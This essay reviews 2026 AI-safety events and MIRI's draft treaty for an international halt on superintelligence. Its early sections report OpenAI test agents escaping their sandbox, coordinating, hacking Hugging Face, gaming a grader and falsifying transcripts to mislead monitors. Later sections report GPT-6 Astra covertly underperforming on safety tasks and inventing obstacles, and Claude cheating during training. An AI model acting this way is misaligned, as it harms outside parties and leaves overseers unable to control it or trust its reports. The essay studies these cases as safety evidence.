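In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where people share AI models and the tools for building them. Nobody had told the agents to do this. OpenAI gives its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning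 and collaboration* (2026).

The test, called ExploitGym, gave each agent a program to break into and hidden data to retrieve as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but they found a way to leave messages for one another and then got onto the internet. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents, out of tens of thousands, used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

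The trouble had started two months earlier, while OpenAI was training new models.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves the first note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent gets onto the internet without permission |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security investigation after the agents' activity crashes an internal service |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board, because repairs have wiped the old one |
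| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces that an AI agent has attacked it, without knowing whose |
| 19 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to discover what its agents have been doing |
| 21 July | OpenAI says publicly that its models were responsible |

One team at OpenAI had seen signs of both the messages and the internet access in late May. But the people leading the response to the July crash did not know about the message board and wiped it by accident. The alert that exposed the agents came 54 days after one of them first reached the internet.

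The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, obtained some private data and got credentials for the company's messaging platform. They then returned to OpenAI's networks and gained full control of a cluster of research computers. OpenAI says the attack did not affect its products or customers' data. It called the incident a "warning shot" and later paused some training and tightened its safety rules.

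### What the agents were trying to do

The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and within hours of setting up the message board they had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the grader would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, while OpenAI puts more emphasis on their search for solutions. The attack was unnecessary for either purpose, because OpenAI's version of the test did not check how an agent had got its answer. The agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

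Many of the agents recognised they were going beyond their task. One reasoned that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized" and joined in anyway. A second held back because of similar doubts, then continued when another agent posted "GO" and a six-minute deadline. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the hacking unethical, and a few tried to stop others from transferring private data.

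This is stronger evidence of goal-directed behaviour than the 2024 test in which OpenAI's o1 model worked around a broken server, since o1 was still doing its assigned job. Some of the July agents stopped working on their own tasks and gathered access, credentials and information that might help the group, which are instrumental goals in MIRI's sense. Other agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the rest of the group.

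But the group's purpose came from the test, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the agents would have pursued it once the test no longer mattered. OpenAI traces part of the behaviour to a training run in which the model had earned rewards for increasingly elaborate cheating. That fits MIRI's claim that training can instil a goal other than the intended one. Rewarding cheating is also a fault that developers can try to fix, and OpenAI has begun rewarding models for stopping safely when a task is impossible.

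The attack is also relevant to Kraus's hope that other AI agents might oppose a takeover. More than half of the agents on the message board joined in, and OpenAI gives no example of one that warned a human. One agent organised much of the work. Of thirty agents that the METR investigators picked at random, nine had received tasks traceable to it. However, the agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. They ran on only a few models, all from one company, so their cooperation is weak evidence about whether rival companies' systems would conspire.

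OpenAI had tested the barriers around the agents, but the agents got through by combining previously unknown software flaws. This is a small example of what the unforeseen-attack argument predicts. But some defences do not depend on knowing the route in advance. OpenAI has programs that read an agent's reasoning and flag signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It estimates that the monitors it had in place by late August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

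That estimate benefits from hindsight, and monitors need records they can trust. The agents wrongly believed that the grader would read their transcripts, so they did a good deal of research into how to falsify them. Wijk and colleagues found successful falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though all the ones they saw were small.

The investigators spent only six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They did not cover the incidents in training or the later attack on OpenAI's networks. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though it accepted free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but the investigators say nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

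### Incidents at Anthropic and elsewhere

Yudkowsky and colleagues also mention a similar incident involving Anthropic in July, on which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced AI, published a report. The agents in that incident "socially engineered" people, which means manipulating them into giving help, access or information. OpenAI's agents had considered a milder step, politely emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and at least one of them had objected.

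In August, *AISN #78*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, reported that Anthropic's models had also escaped internal testing and hacked companies (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). This may have been a separate episode. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more cases across all the major AI companies in which agents clearly acted against what their developers or users intended.

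MIRI's argument applies whichever company builds a superintelligence. The same kind of failure appeared at several companies, which gives this some support. But these companies all use similar training methods and tests, so a fault in those methods would show up everywhere even if it was fairly easy to correct.

### Mythos and the flood of software flaws

In April 2026 Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because of a leap in its hacking ability. Yudkowsky and colleagues write that the company had "stumbled upon" this ability. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. It found the evidence unclear on how much better Mythos was at finding flaws in practice.

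Finding flaws matters more to MIRI's case than exploiting known ones quickly, because an AI that finds flaws nobody has imagined is closer to the adversary in the unforeseen-attack argument. An AI that quickly exploits known flaws gives defenders less time to make repairs, but they still know what to repair.

The technology site Clubic reported that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for all of 2025 (*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, November 2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

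Attackers did not exploit a larger share of newly discovered flaws, even though many more were found. But 1.4% of 100,000 flaws is 1,400, while 1.4% of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. If the share was steady, attackers exploited about twice as many flaws as the year before, and they may still exploit some of those recorded late in the year. Some of the increase in discoveries also helps defenders, because many people look for flaws in order to repair them.

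### The warning about encryption

On 2 December 2026 the NSA, the US agency that makes and breaks codes, issued a joint statement with two other agencies that deal with computer security. They said American AI companies had recently disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptography in current use. They judged that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography, but that industry and government needed to upgrade their systems quickly.

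The agencies did not say what the discoveries were or which systems they affected. A cryptography researcher quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto) called such a warning from the NSA rare and was "fairly surprised" by it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reports that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to newer methods. The NSA also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to remove several older methods, but did not say that anyone had broken or weakened them (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

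Defenders had worked for years on replacing some common encryption methods that a large quantum computer could break. In June 2026 a presidential order gave US agencies until 2035 to finish changing over, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Few people had planned for the possibility that AI might find new mathematical weaknesses before anybody had such a computer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, concludes that anyone with a fixed list of what AI will do is reasoning from a bad premise. MIRI would agree, but the episode also shows that preparations for one danger can help against another.

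Research that Anthropic had announced a few days earlier comes closer to MIRI's argument. It described how a powerful model might attack cryptography based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some of the new quantum-resistant standards also use lattices. If somebody turned the research into a practical attack, defenders who had adopted those standards to protect against quantum computers would have replaced one vulnerable system with another.

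This has not happened. Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems, though they lowered its long-term confidence in some kinds of lattice. It shared the results with the government and outside cryptographers before publication. Matishak and Martin add that it was unclear whether the agencies' warning referred to this work, and that the NSA left the lattice-based standards unchanged.

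Even a successful upgrade could come too late for some secrets. The NSA says adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later, and no new method can protect a message somebody has already copied.

### Poor work on safety research

In November 2026 OpenAI published a finding that bears on the disputed hope that AI could help solve alignment. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* describes matched coding tasks that OpenAI gave to its model GPT-6 Astra. The model completed about 16% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on making AI more capable, but about 10% when OpenAI presented it as safety research. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

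GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some tasks without telling its users. OpenAI staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. OpenAI associated the drop in quality with the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching other models to evade monitors. The company thought an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. The drop grew larger during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behaviour, but OpenAI could not find the exact cause.

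Ethical doubts are a familiar human motive, which fits Barnett and his co-authors' point that the faults of present models are recognisably human. But OpenAI had not chosen this behaviour, and its monitors mostly missed it. This is only weak evidence that monitors would also have missed the July attack, because breaking into a company leaves more obvious signs than giving up on a difficult problem.

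The result is a serious warning for anyone who expects to hand alignment research over to AI. OpenAI could measure the gap because it had comparable tasks and a way to grade them. If a model quietly held back on an open research problem, people might conclude that the problem was hard. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's doubt that people could recognise good alignment work, though GPT-6 Astra's poor performance does not rule out that a model people understand better could help.

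### MIRI's reading

MIRI's leaders gave their view of the year on 16 September, the book's first anniversary, before the Astra finding and the encryption warning. In *One Year Closer*, Yudkowsky and colleagues follow Dwarkesh Patel in describing the OpenAI incident as a series of secret AI "civilizations". By their account, groups of agents formed, disappeared and formed again over the summer. The agents chose leaders, pressured one another, acquired resources, made sacrifices for the group and investigated "their own mortality".

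Much of this matches what the METR investigators found, but "civilization" overstates a few days of messages about cheating on a test. The interest in mortality is also ambiguous. MIRI predicts that a goal-directed AI will try to stay switched on, but an agent can work out when its run will end without trying to prevent it.

Yudkowsky and colleagues also complain that OpenAI only "kinda-sorta" came clean at the end of July, and that the truth was much worse than its first announcements implied. OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July, a day after it linked its agents to the attack. But the public learned much more in August, including how the agents had cooperated beforehand. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #79* that members of Congress then demanded urgent action.

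How far these events should move someone towards MIRI's view depends on what they expected before. Suppose a person thinks MIRI's view and a rival view are equally likely. To use invented figures, suppose also that an incident like the July attack had a 90% chance of happening by now under MIRI's view. If the rival view is that well-behaved models will stay well behaved, the chance under that view might have been 20%. The attack should then raise the person's confidence in MIRI's view from 50% to about 82%. But researchers who expect gradual progress have long predicted failures that people can learn from. If the chance under their view was 75%, the person's confidence in MIRI's view should rise only to about 55%.

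### The case that extinction does not follow

The July attack also has a more reassuring reading. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained it without knowing who was responsible. The agents were noisy, disagreed over tactics and depended on computers that OpenAI could switch off. A company with far fewer resources than a government noticed them within days, and they never came close to threatening anyone's life.

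This is fair to Hugging Face but too generous to OpenAI, whose agents were still extending their control of OpenAI's own networks a week after the break-in. The attack on Hugging Face also slowed on 12 July partly because many of the agents' runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then. A list of known incidents also can't show how often people fail to notice one. MIRI expects a superintelligence to be much better than these agents at staying hidden, so catching the agents is only weak evidence that people would catch a superintelligence.

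Patel (2026), in *Ajeya Cotra*, interviewed one of the METR investigators under the subtitle "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." If that is right, the attack is useful mainly if people act on it. A late discovery that leads to better monitoring would support those who expect humanity to learn as it goes. MIRI worries that a more capable system will arrive before people have applied the lessons of the last one.

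The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of claims about AI, rejects the inference that because AI is dangerous, it will cause human extinction. Marcus (2026) wrote *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* in response to a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic who said on television that humanity might be gone in five years. Marcus accepts that AI has real risks and that superintelligence will presumably exist one day, but he does not think machines are trying to take over the world now or will be soon.

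He says that even if they were, and even if nobody could unplug them, someone would still have to explain how motive and superintelligence would lead to the death of every human. He has never seen anyone do this with "nuance and sophistication". He considers the book the best attempt so far and praises it as a call to take the risks seriously, but finds its account of the extinction itself unconvincing. In his view, people who predict a war between humans and machines know nothing about how wars work.

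Marcus is right that the incidents of 2026 do not fill this gap. Stolen credentials and unknown software flaws show that agents can surprise their developers, but to cause extinction an AI would also need to take lasting control and then have a reason to do things that kill everyone. RAND's researchers examined that last step closely, but their results were inconclusive. MIRI usually replies that nobody can describe a much cleverer opponent's winning moves in advance. That argument supports the possibility of extinction better than it supports a probability above 90%.

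Marcus also argues that a decade of warnings about extinction has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors who hear that the technology is powerful enough to kill everyone invest billions more. If so, MIRI's publicity may have sped up the work it wants to stop. That would be a reason for MIRI to reconsider its strategy, but not evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill people.

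## MIRI's proposal for an international halt

In November 2025 MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), to show how a worldwide ban on developing superintelligence might work. It has fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The team calls its numbers best guesses and admits that governments do not yet have the political will to sign such an agreement.

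### Why MIRI wants a worldwide ban

Safety rules usually improve after accidents, but MIRI's argument about the first critical try leaves no room for that.

One careful developer or country stopping alone would not help much either. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, they expect another developer to catch up within a couple of years. Yudkowsky therefore has little interest in which company is most responsible. The Decoder, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" researchers warn*, reports that he told the *New York Times* that OpenAI's management is noticeably worse than the rest and some of Anthropic's employees noticeably better, but that the law should treat them all the same. He said he would count anything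 less than an effective treaty as "a sad little consolation prize on the way to death".

If leaders shared MIRI's view that nobody would control a superintelligence (in its words, "the ASI has you"), they would have no reason to race to build one, and each country would gain from a ban even if it distrusted the others. Nuclear treaties are harder in this respect, because a country that cheats gets a weapon it can use. But a government that thinks it could control a superintelligence would still be tempted to cheat, so the treaty needs either leaders who accept MIRI's argument or very good inspections.

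Some researchers hope that a short pause would be enough, because AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues concede that this might work if developers became much more cautious, but like Yudkowsky and Soares they doubt that an AI would be both clever enough to help and safe enough to use. They think the first AIs able to do this research are unlikely to be aligned, and that people are unlikely to get useful work from misaligned ones, though they argue this only briefly.

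MIRI is almost as doubtful about a well-funded crash programme run by people. It says that few experts can recognise a fatal flaw in an alignment proposal, and that whoever ran the programme would have to pick those experts out from many people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas.

### The off switch

As a first step, MIRI wants governments to build what it calls an "off switch" for advanced AI development. Governments would identify the developers, track the hardware and restrict advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites. They would also decide in advance who could order a shutdown and how to carry it out.

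A government could support the off switch without agreeing to a ban. MIRI suggests it would also be useful in smaller emergencies, such as bots spreading false information during an epidemic, or AIs that get stuck in loops and slow down the internet. Without preparation, officials might lose time to lawsuits and arguments about who was in charge.

An off switch is useful only if somebody knows when to use it. OpenAI could have switched off its agents at any time before they attacked Hugging Face, but the people able to do so did not understand what the agents were doing. MIRI accepts that the switch would prevent extinction only if it reached far enough and governments used it soon enough.

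### What developers could still train

In Article I of the draft, each country promises not to build superintelligence. Each country also promises not to do anything that brings superintelligence materially closer, because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins. Article II defines a superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test whether an AI could do that, so the other articles mostly regulate things that inspectors can count.

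Article III puts an Executive Council in charge. Its only members at first are the United States and China, and both must agree to any action it takes. A Coalition Technical Body does the daily work, but either country can veto its decisions.

Article IV limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model.

| Operations used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 | Anyone may train a model without reporting it |
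| From 10^22 to 10^24 | The developer must report its code and data first, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors |
| More than 10^24 | Banned, though the Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10^23 spent on further training of a model that predates the agreement | Banned |

The authors would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training it. They chose a limit of 10^24 operations because they did not expect models trained with that much computation to be dangerous with the algorithms of 2025. Some developers had already exceeded this limit. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models were above the limit. People could go on using these models under the proposal,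 partly because many are public and nobody could recall every copy.

### Tracking the chips

Large training runs need thousands of specialised chips, which are easier to find than software. Article V requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. A cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10^24 in less than three hours, so occasional inspections would not be enough.

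Governments would have 120 days to find and register all these clusters. An appendix gives a staggered timetable, with clusters of more than 10,000 chips registered on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100 and the smallest within two years. The two timetables conflict for the smallest clusters, which are the easiest to hide.

Under Article VI, monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. This is practical because few companies can make the chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

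Article VII covers how owners use their chips. Inspectors could install cameras, measure electricity use and rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so slower cables could prevent training while letting people use existing AI. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors could not check.

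### Limits on research

Chip limits alone would not stop progress, because researchers could find ways to train better models on the same chips. Article VIII therefore restricts research into more efficient AI chips, better training methods for general-purpose AI, and ways to spread training across many small sites. Researchers could still develop AI for particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling. Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no way to make the ban last without it.

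Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research, keep track of where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. MIRI estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and MIRI admits that a few researchers with ordinary computers might be enough to develop a different kind of AI.

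### Inspections, force and withdrawal

Article X deals with secret projects. It promises asylum to whistleblowers and lets governments use satellites and other intelligence to watch one another. The Council could also order up to twenty surprise inspections a year in each country, which would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

However, both Council members, China and the United States, must approve each inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. Under Article XI, either could also block a finding that it had broken the agreement. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the Technical Body's information and letting each run its own investigations. Even so, if one of the two most advanced AI powers suspected the other of hiding a site, it would have to rely mainly on spying and threats.

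Under Article XII, a country with credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. It would normally have to try sanctions and diplomacy first, but it would not need the Council's permission. It would have to explain publicly what would make it stop, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. The Council would review the attack afterwards, and if the attack met these conditions, other members would promise not to retaliate.

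Articles XIII and XIV provide for amendments, a review every three years and tests of new models. Article XV lets a country leave with twelve months' notice, during which it must give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. After it leaves, other countries could still attack it if it tried to build superintelligence.

### How better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

The most difficult technical problem is that 10^24 operations produce a more capable model every year. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates a faster fall, by a factor of about six. Epoch AI explains that the method behind this estimate separates gains due to more compute from gains due to better software.

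At the sixfold rate, one operation after two years achieves as much as 36 (6 × 6) did at the start. A developer who obeyed the limit could then train a model that would have taken 3.6 × 10^25 operations when the agreement began.

| Years since the start | What 10^24 operations are worth at threefold progress | What they are worth at sixfold progress | Limit needed to cancel sixfold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
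| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 6 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^23 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^22 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 2.2 × 10^26 | 4.6 × 10^21 |

By the third year, the limit would have to fall below the amount of compute that anyone can now use without reporting it. MIRI published the draft a year ago, so at the sixfold rate the draft's limit is already about six times too high by its own standard.

A figure from Anthropic has since made the problem look more urgent. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, wrote on X in early December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations, including some more capable than any before them. Outsiders had typically guessed higher. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called this "really bad news" for most proposed agreements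 that depend on monitoring compute. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most", so the largest Claude models might have used more.

Training a model with 10^26 operations uses 100 times MIRI's limit. If the computation needed to reach the same capability falls sixfold each year, developers could train an equally capable model within the limit after about 2.6 years, or after about 4.2 years if it falls threefold. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the waits would be about 1.3 and 2.1 years.

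Scher and colleagues mainly respond that the agreement would stop most of this progress. The 36-fold figure applies only if the research ban fails completely. If, for illustration, the ban cut the yearly improvement to 1.2-fold, the computing power allowed under the limit would be only 1.44 times as effective after two years. Developers of monitored models could use only approved techniques, so a new discovery would not automatically make these models more capable. The head of the Technical Body could also lower the limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both the United States and China approved it.

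These measures would not help much against a hidden project that used a new algorithm. If algorithms became six times more efficient each year, then after two years 16 unmonitored chips could do in about 20 days what once took them two years. To restore the original safety margin, governments would have to monitor anything more powerful than about half of one H100. Scher and colleagues do not want to monitor consumer computers and doubt that anyone could. Their proposed agreement therefore depends more on the research ban than on the compute limit, although research is much harder to inspect.

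The research ban has also become harder to enforce since 2025, because AI now does some of the research. When Scher and colleagues wrote the draft, they thought existing AIs were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer. Anthropic now writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems increasingly help to build their own successors. Officials could interview every human researcher and still miss a data centre full of AIs looking for better training methods. Inspectors would have to check what existing models were working on, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. Scher and colleagues warned that delay would make such checks necessary and that they might eventually become impossible. This supports acting soon, but it also means that the 2025 draft needs stricter rules for existing models.

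### Could a country cheat?

MIRI thinks governments could find data centres with 10,000 chips from satellite images and electricity use. It is unsure whether they could find sites with 1,000 chips, and expects sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. It estimates that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. 1% of the lower estimate, or 1,000 chips, could perform 10^24 operations in twelve days.

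Supporters of a halt argue that a secret project would need suppliers, technicians and researchers, any of whom might report it. A large project would probably leak eventually, but one that needs only a few weeks might finish before it does.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, studied the easier problem of checking whether AI companies had moved computing power away from making AI more capable. They concluded that companies' basic records would not be reliable enough under strong pressure to cheat, but that better auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. That might be good enough for a slowdown, but a total ban leaves less room for error. If 60,000 chips out of a million (6%) went undetected, they could reach MIRI's limit in about five hours.

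### Power, lost benefits and war

The agreement would give the United States and China unusual power over everyone else's research. A university in Brazil that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written permission from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Other countries could propose changes to the agreement, but the Council could ignore their suggestions. A government could also use the monitoring of chips and researchers to control its own citizens.

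Scher and colleagues accept the risk of authoritarian government but argue that the present course is worse. If somebody built an aligned superintelligence, they say, perhaps one to ten people would control it, with little public oversight. This is a reasonable reply to someone more optimistic than MIRI about alignment. On MIRI's own view, nobody would control the superintelligence, and the choice is between a risk of authoritarian government and probable extinction. Scher and colleagues describe the safeguards in the draft only in general terms, and their reply does not show that these would work.

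The ban would also have drawbacks even if every government behaved well. Scher and colleagues list lost benefits from more capable AI, losses for industry and financial markets, and the end of the American lead. They think the halt might last for decades. They would want to lift it only after alignment researchers had years of successful work behind them, experts agreed that the methods worked, and governments had strong controls against misuse. They say a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough. If more capable AI would have cured a common cancer, many people would die because of the delay. Scher and colleagues hope to prevent some of these deaths by allowing specialised medical AI, but the ban would still rule out the general-purpose systems that many researchers expect to help most.

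They answer that governments do not accept even a 10% chance of extinction in any other field. This argument does not depend on MIRI's estimate of more than 90%, but it assumes that a ban would remove most of the risk.

The power to attack data centres is the most dangerous part of the proposal. MIRI says that openly stating the threat should make attacks less likely, because nobody would start a project they expected others to destroy. Its precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. But neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons, whereas an attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war, and a country outside the agreement would have made no promise against retaliating. Deterrence could also fail if leaders believed that superintelligence would be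 safe and that a rival was bluffing.

The proposal's other precedents also have mixed records. Most countries have complied with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. The world survived those failures, but if MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single failure of its treaty could lead to human extinction.

### What a treaty needs beyond the book's argument

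Someone could accept everything Yudkowsky and Soares say about superintelligence and still reject this treaty. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, used the book to test a method for checking whether decision-makers understand a safety argument. They divided its central claim into four parts, all of which must be true:

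- Developers can reach superintelligence with current techniques.
- A superintelligence built this way would not be aligned with human survival.
- It would overpower human oversight.
- The first fatal failure would be irreversible, and people would get no usable warning.

Together these four claims support the conclusion that building superintelligence would cause a catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues say that the case for stopping now by treaty must also show that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must adopt it now. They think the book argues for these two further claims "far less fully" than for the first four. Scher and colleagues fill some of this gap by explaining why they reject a shorter pause, a later pause and a reliance on defensive technology.

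To show that a treaty is best, MIRI has to compare it with the alternatives, including the pacing of development that Anthropic's chief executive has called for and the slower development that some campaigners want. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of extinction is 10% on the present course, 4% under strict regulation and 3% under a worldwide ban that some countries might break. The ban is the safest choice, but only by one percentage point over regulation, so the drawbacks of a long halt and the risk of war matter much more. If regulation left the risk at 9%, the case for a ban would be far stronger. MIRI expects regulation to achieve very little because it thinks nobody, including a regulator, knows how to align a superintelligence. Barrett and colleagues point out that new training techniques might produce safer systems, which the book's argument about current techniques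 does not cover.

The case for acting now depends partly on which mistakes governments could later correct. Barrett and colleagues note that a country could sign the treaty and later withdraw, or refuse at first and sign later. MIRI would answer that waiting could become irreversible without anyone noticing, because nobody knows when the point of no return will come. Signing would also be hard to reverse, because Article XV requires a country that withdraws to give up its chips.

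Scher and colleagues offer a gradual route. The United States and China would start by issuing a joint declaration and sharing some information, then notify each other of large training runs, and only later accept limits. This would let them test inspection methods before relying on them. But it would take time, which is a problem if a halt is as urgent as MIRI says.

A country could also act alone. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (Reason, November 2026). Like MIRI's proposal, it aims to stop development before superintelligence exists,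 but it could not close laboratories in other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause in the United States alone might gain only about six months. The bill could still be useful preparation for a treaty, since each member would need domestic laws to enforce the ban. It has not become law, and Casar has named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

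## How Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind differ from MIRI

MIRI's proposed treaty would end most of the work of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The companies' heads, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, all signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Like MIRI, the companies expect AI to go beyond human level, and none claims to know yet how to align a superintelligence. But they keep building AI because they think developers can learn to control it as it improves.

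### Anthropic: a risk that depends on the builder

Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) describes three scenarios. In the optimistic one, existing techniques are almost good enough. In the middle one, advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, but a lot of scientific work can prevent it. In the pessimistic one, nobody can control a system much more capable than people, so nobody should build one.

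Anthropic said it did not know which of these worlds we live in. It promised to treat the pessimistic one as possible until it had good evidence against it, and to raise the alarm if the evidence supported it. It also considered a nearly pessimistic world, in which it might be right to halt AI progress while safety research continued. That is close to what MIRI believes and recommends, so the two organisations disagree mainly about which world we are in. Anthropic admitted that signs of the worse worlds might be sudden and hard to spot.

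Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks the chance of disaster depends on what developers do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He thinks careful training, good tools for looking inside models and a willingness to hold a model back can make the risk very small. MIRI, by contrast, expects a careful company to do no better than a careless one.

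In a long essay early in 2026, Amodei replied to the claim that doom is inevitable, though he accepts more of MIRI's case than the essay's tone suggests. He thinks a data centre full of AIs smarter than Nobel Prize winners would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if they chose to. He doubts that other AIs would reliably stop them, because companies use similar training methods, which could fail in the same way everywhere. He also agrees that testing is unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised some of its safety tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model's internal workings to make it believe that nobody was testing it, it behaved worse.

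Amodei disputes the idea that AIs would choose to take over. Pessimists argue that an AI trained on many different tasks will learn that power helps with nearly all of them, and so will seek it whatever the task. Amodei considers this a vague argument that people have mistaken for proof. He says it relies on a hidden assumption, that an AI must be "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal". Anthropic's researchers have instead found that models pick up many humanlike characters from human writing, and that later training seems to select among them. A model that has learned to act like a conscientious employee may finish a long project without seizing power, because it has learned how such a person works as well as what result to reach.

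Anthropic therefore trains its Claude models on a "constitution", a document that describes the character and values it wants them to have and explains why. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *On the Adolescence of Technology* objects that the idea of a single-minded AI is "a carefully argued conclusion", not a hidden assumption. An AI could want something very complicated and still pursue it ruthlessly. This is a fair answer to the word "narrow", since an AI with complicated goals would also have reason to avoid being switched off. But it does not show that training produces an AI that judges everything by its results, which Amodei doubts.

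One of his examples shows how Anthropic hopes to make progress. Researchers gave Claude training tasks in which it could cheat, but told it not to. Claude cheated anyway and then became destructive in other ways, as though it had decided it was a bad person. The researchers then asked it to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them find faults in the tasks, and that solved the problem. They would probably not have worked this out without a real model to study.

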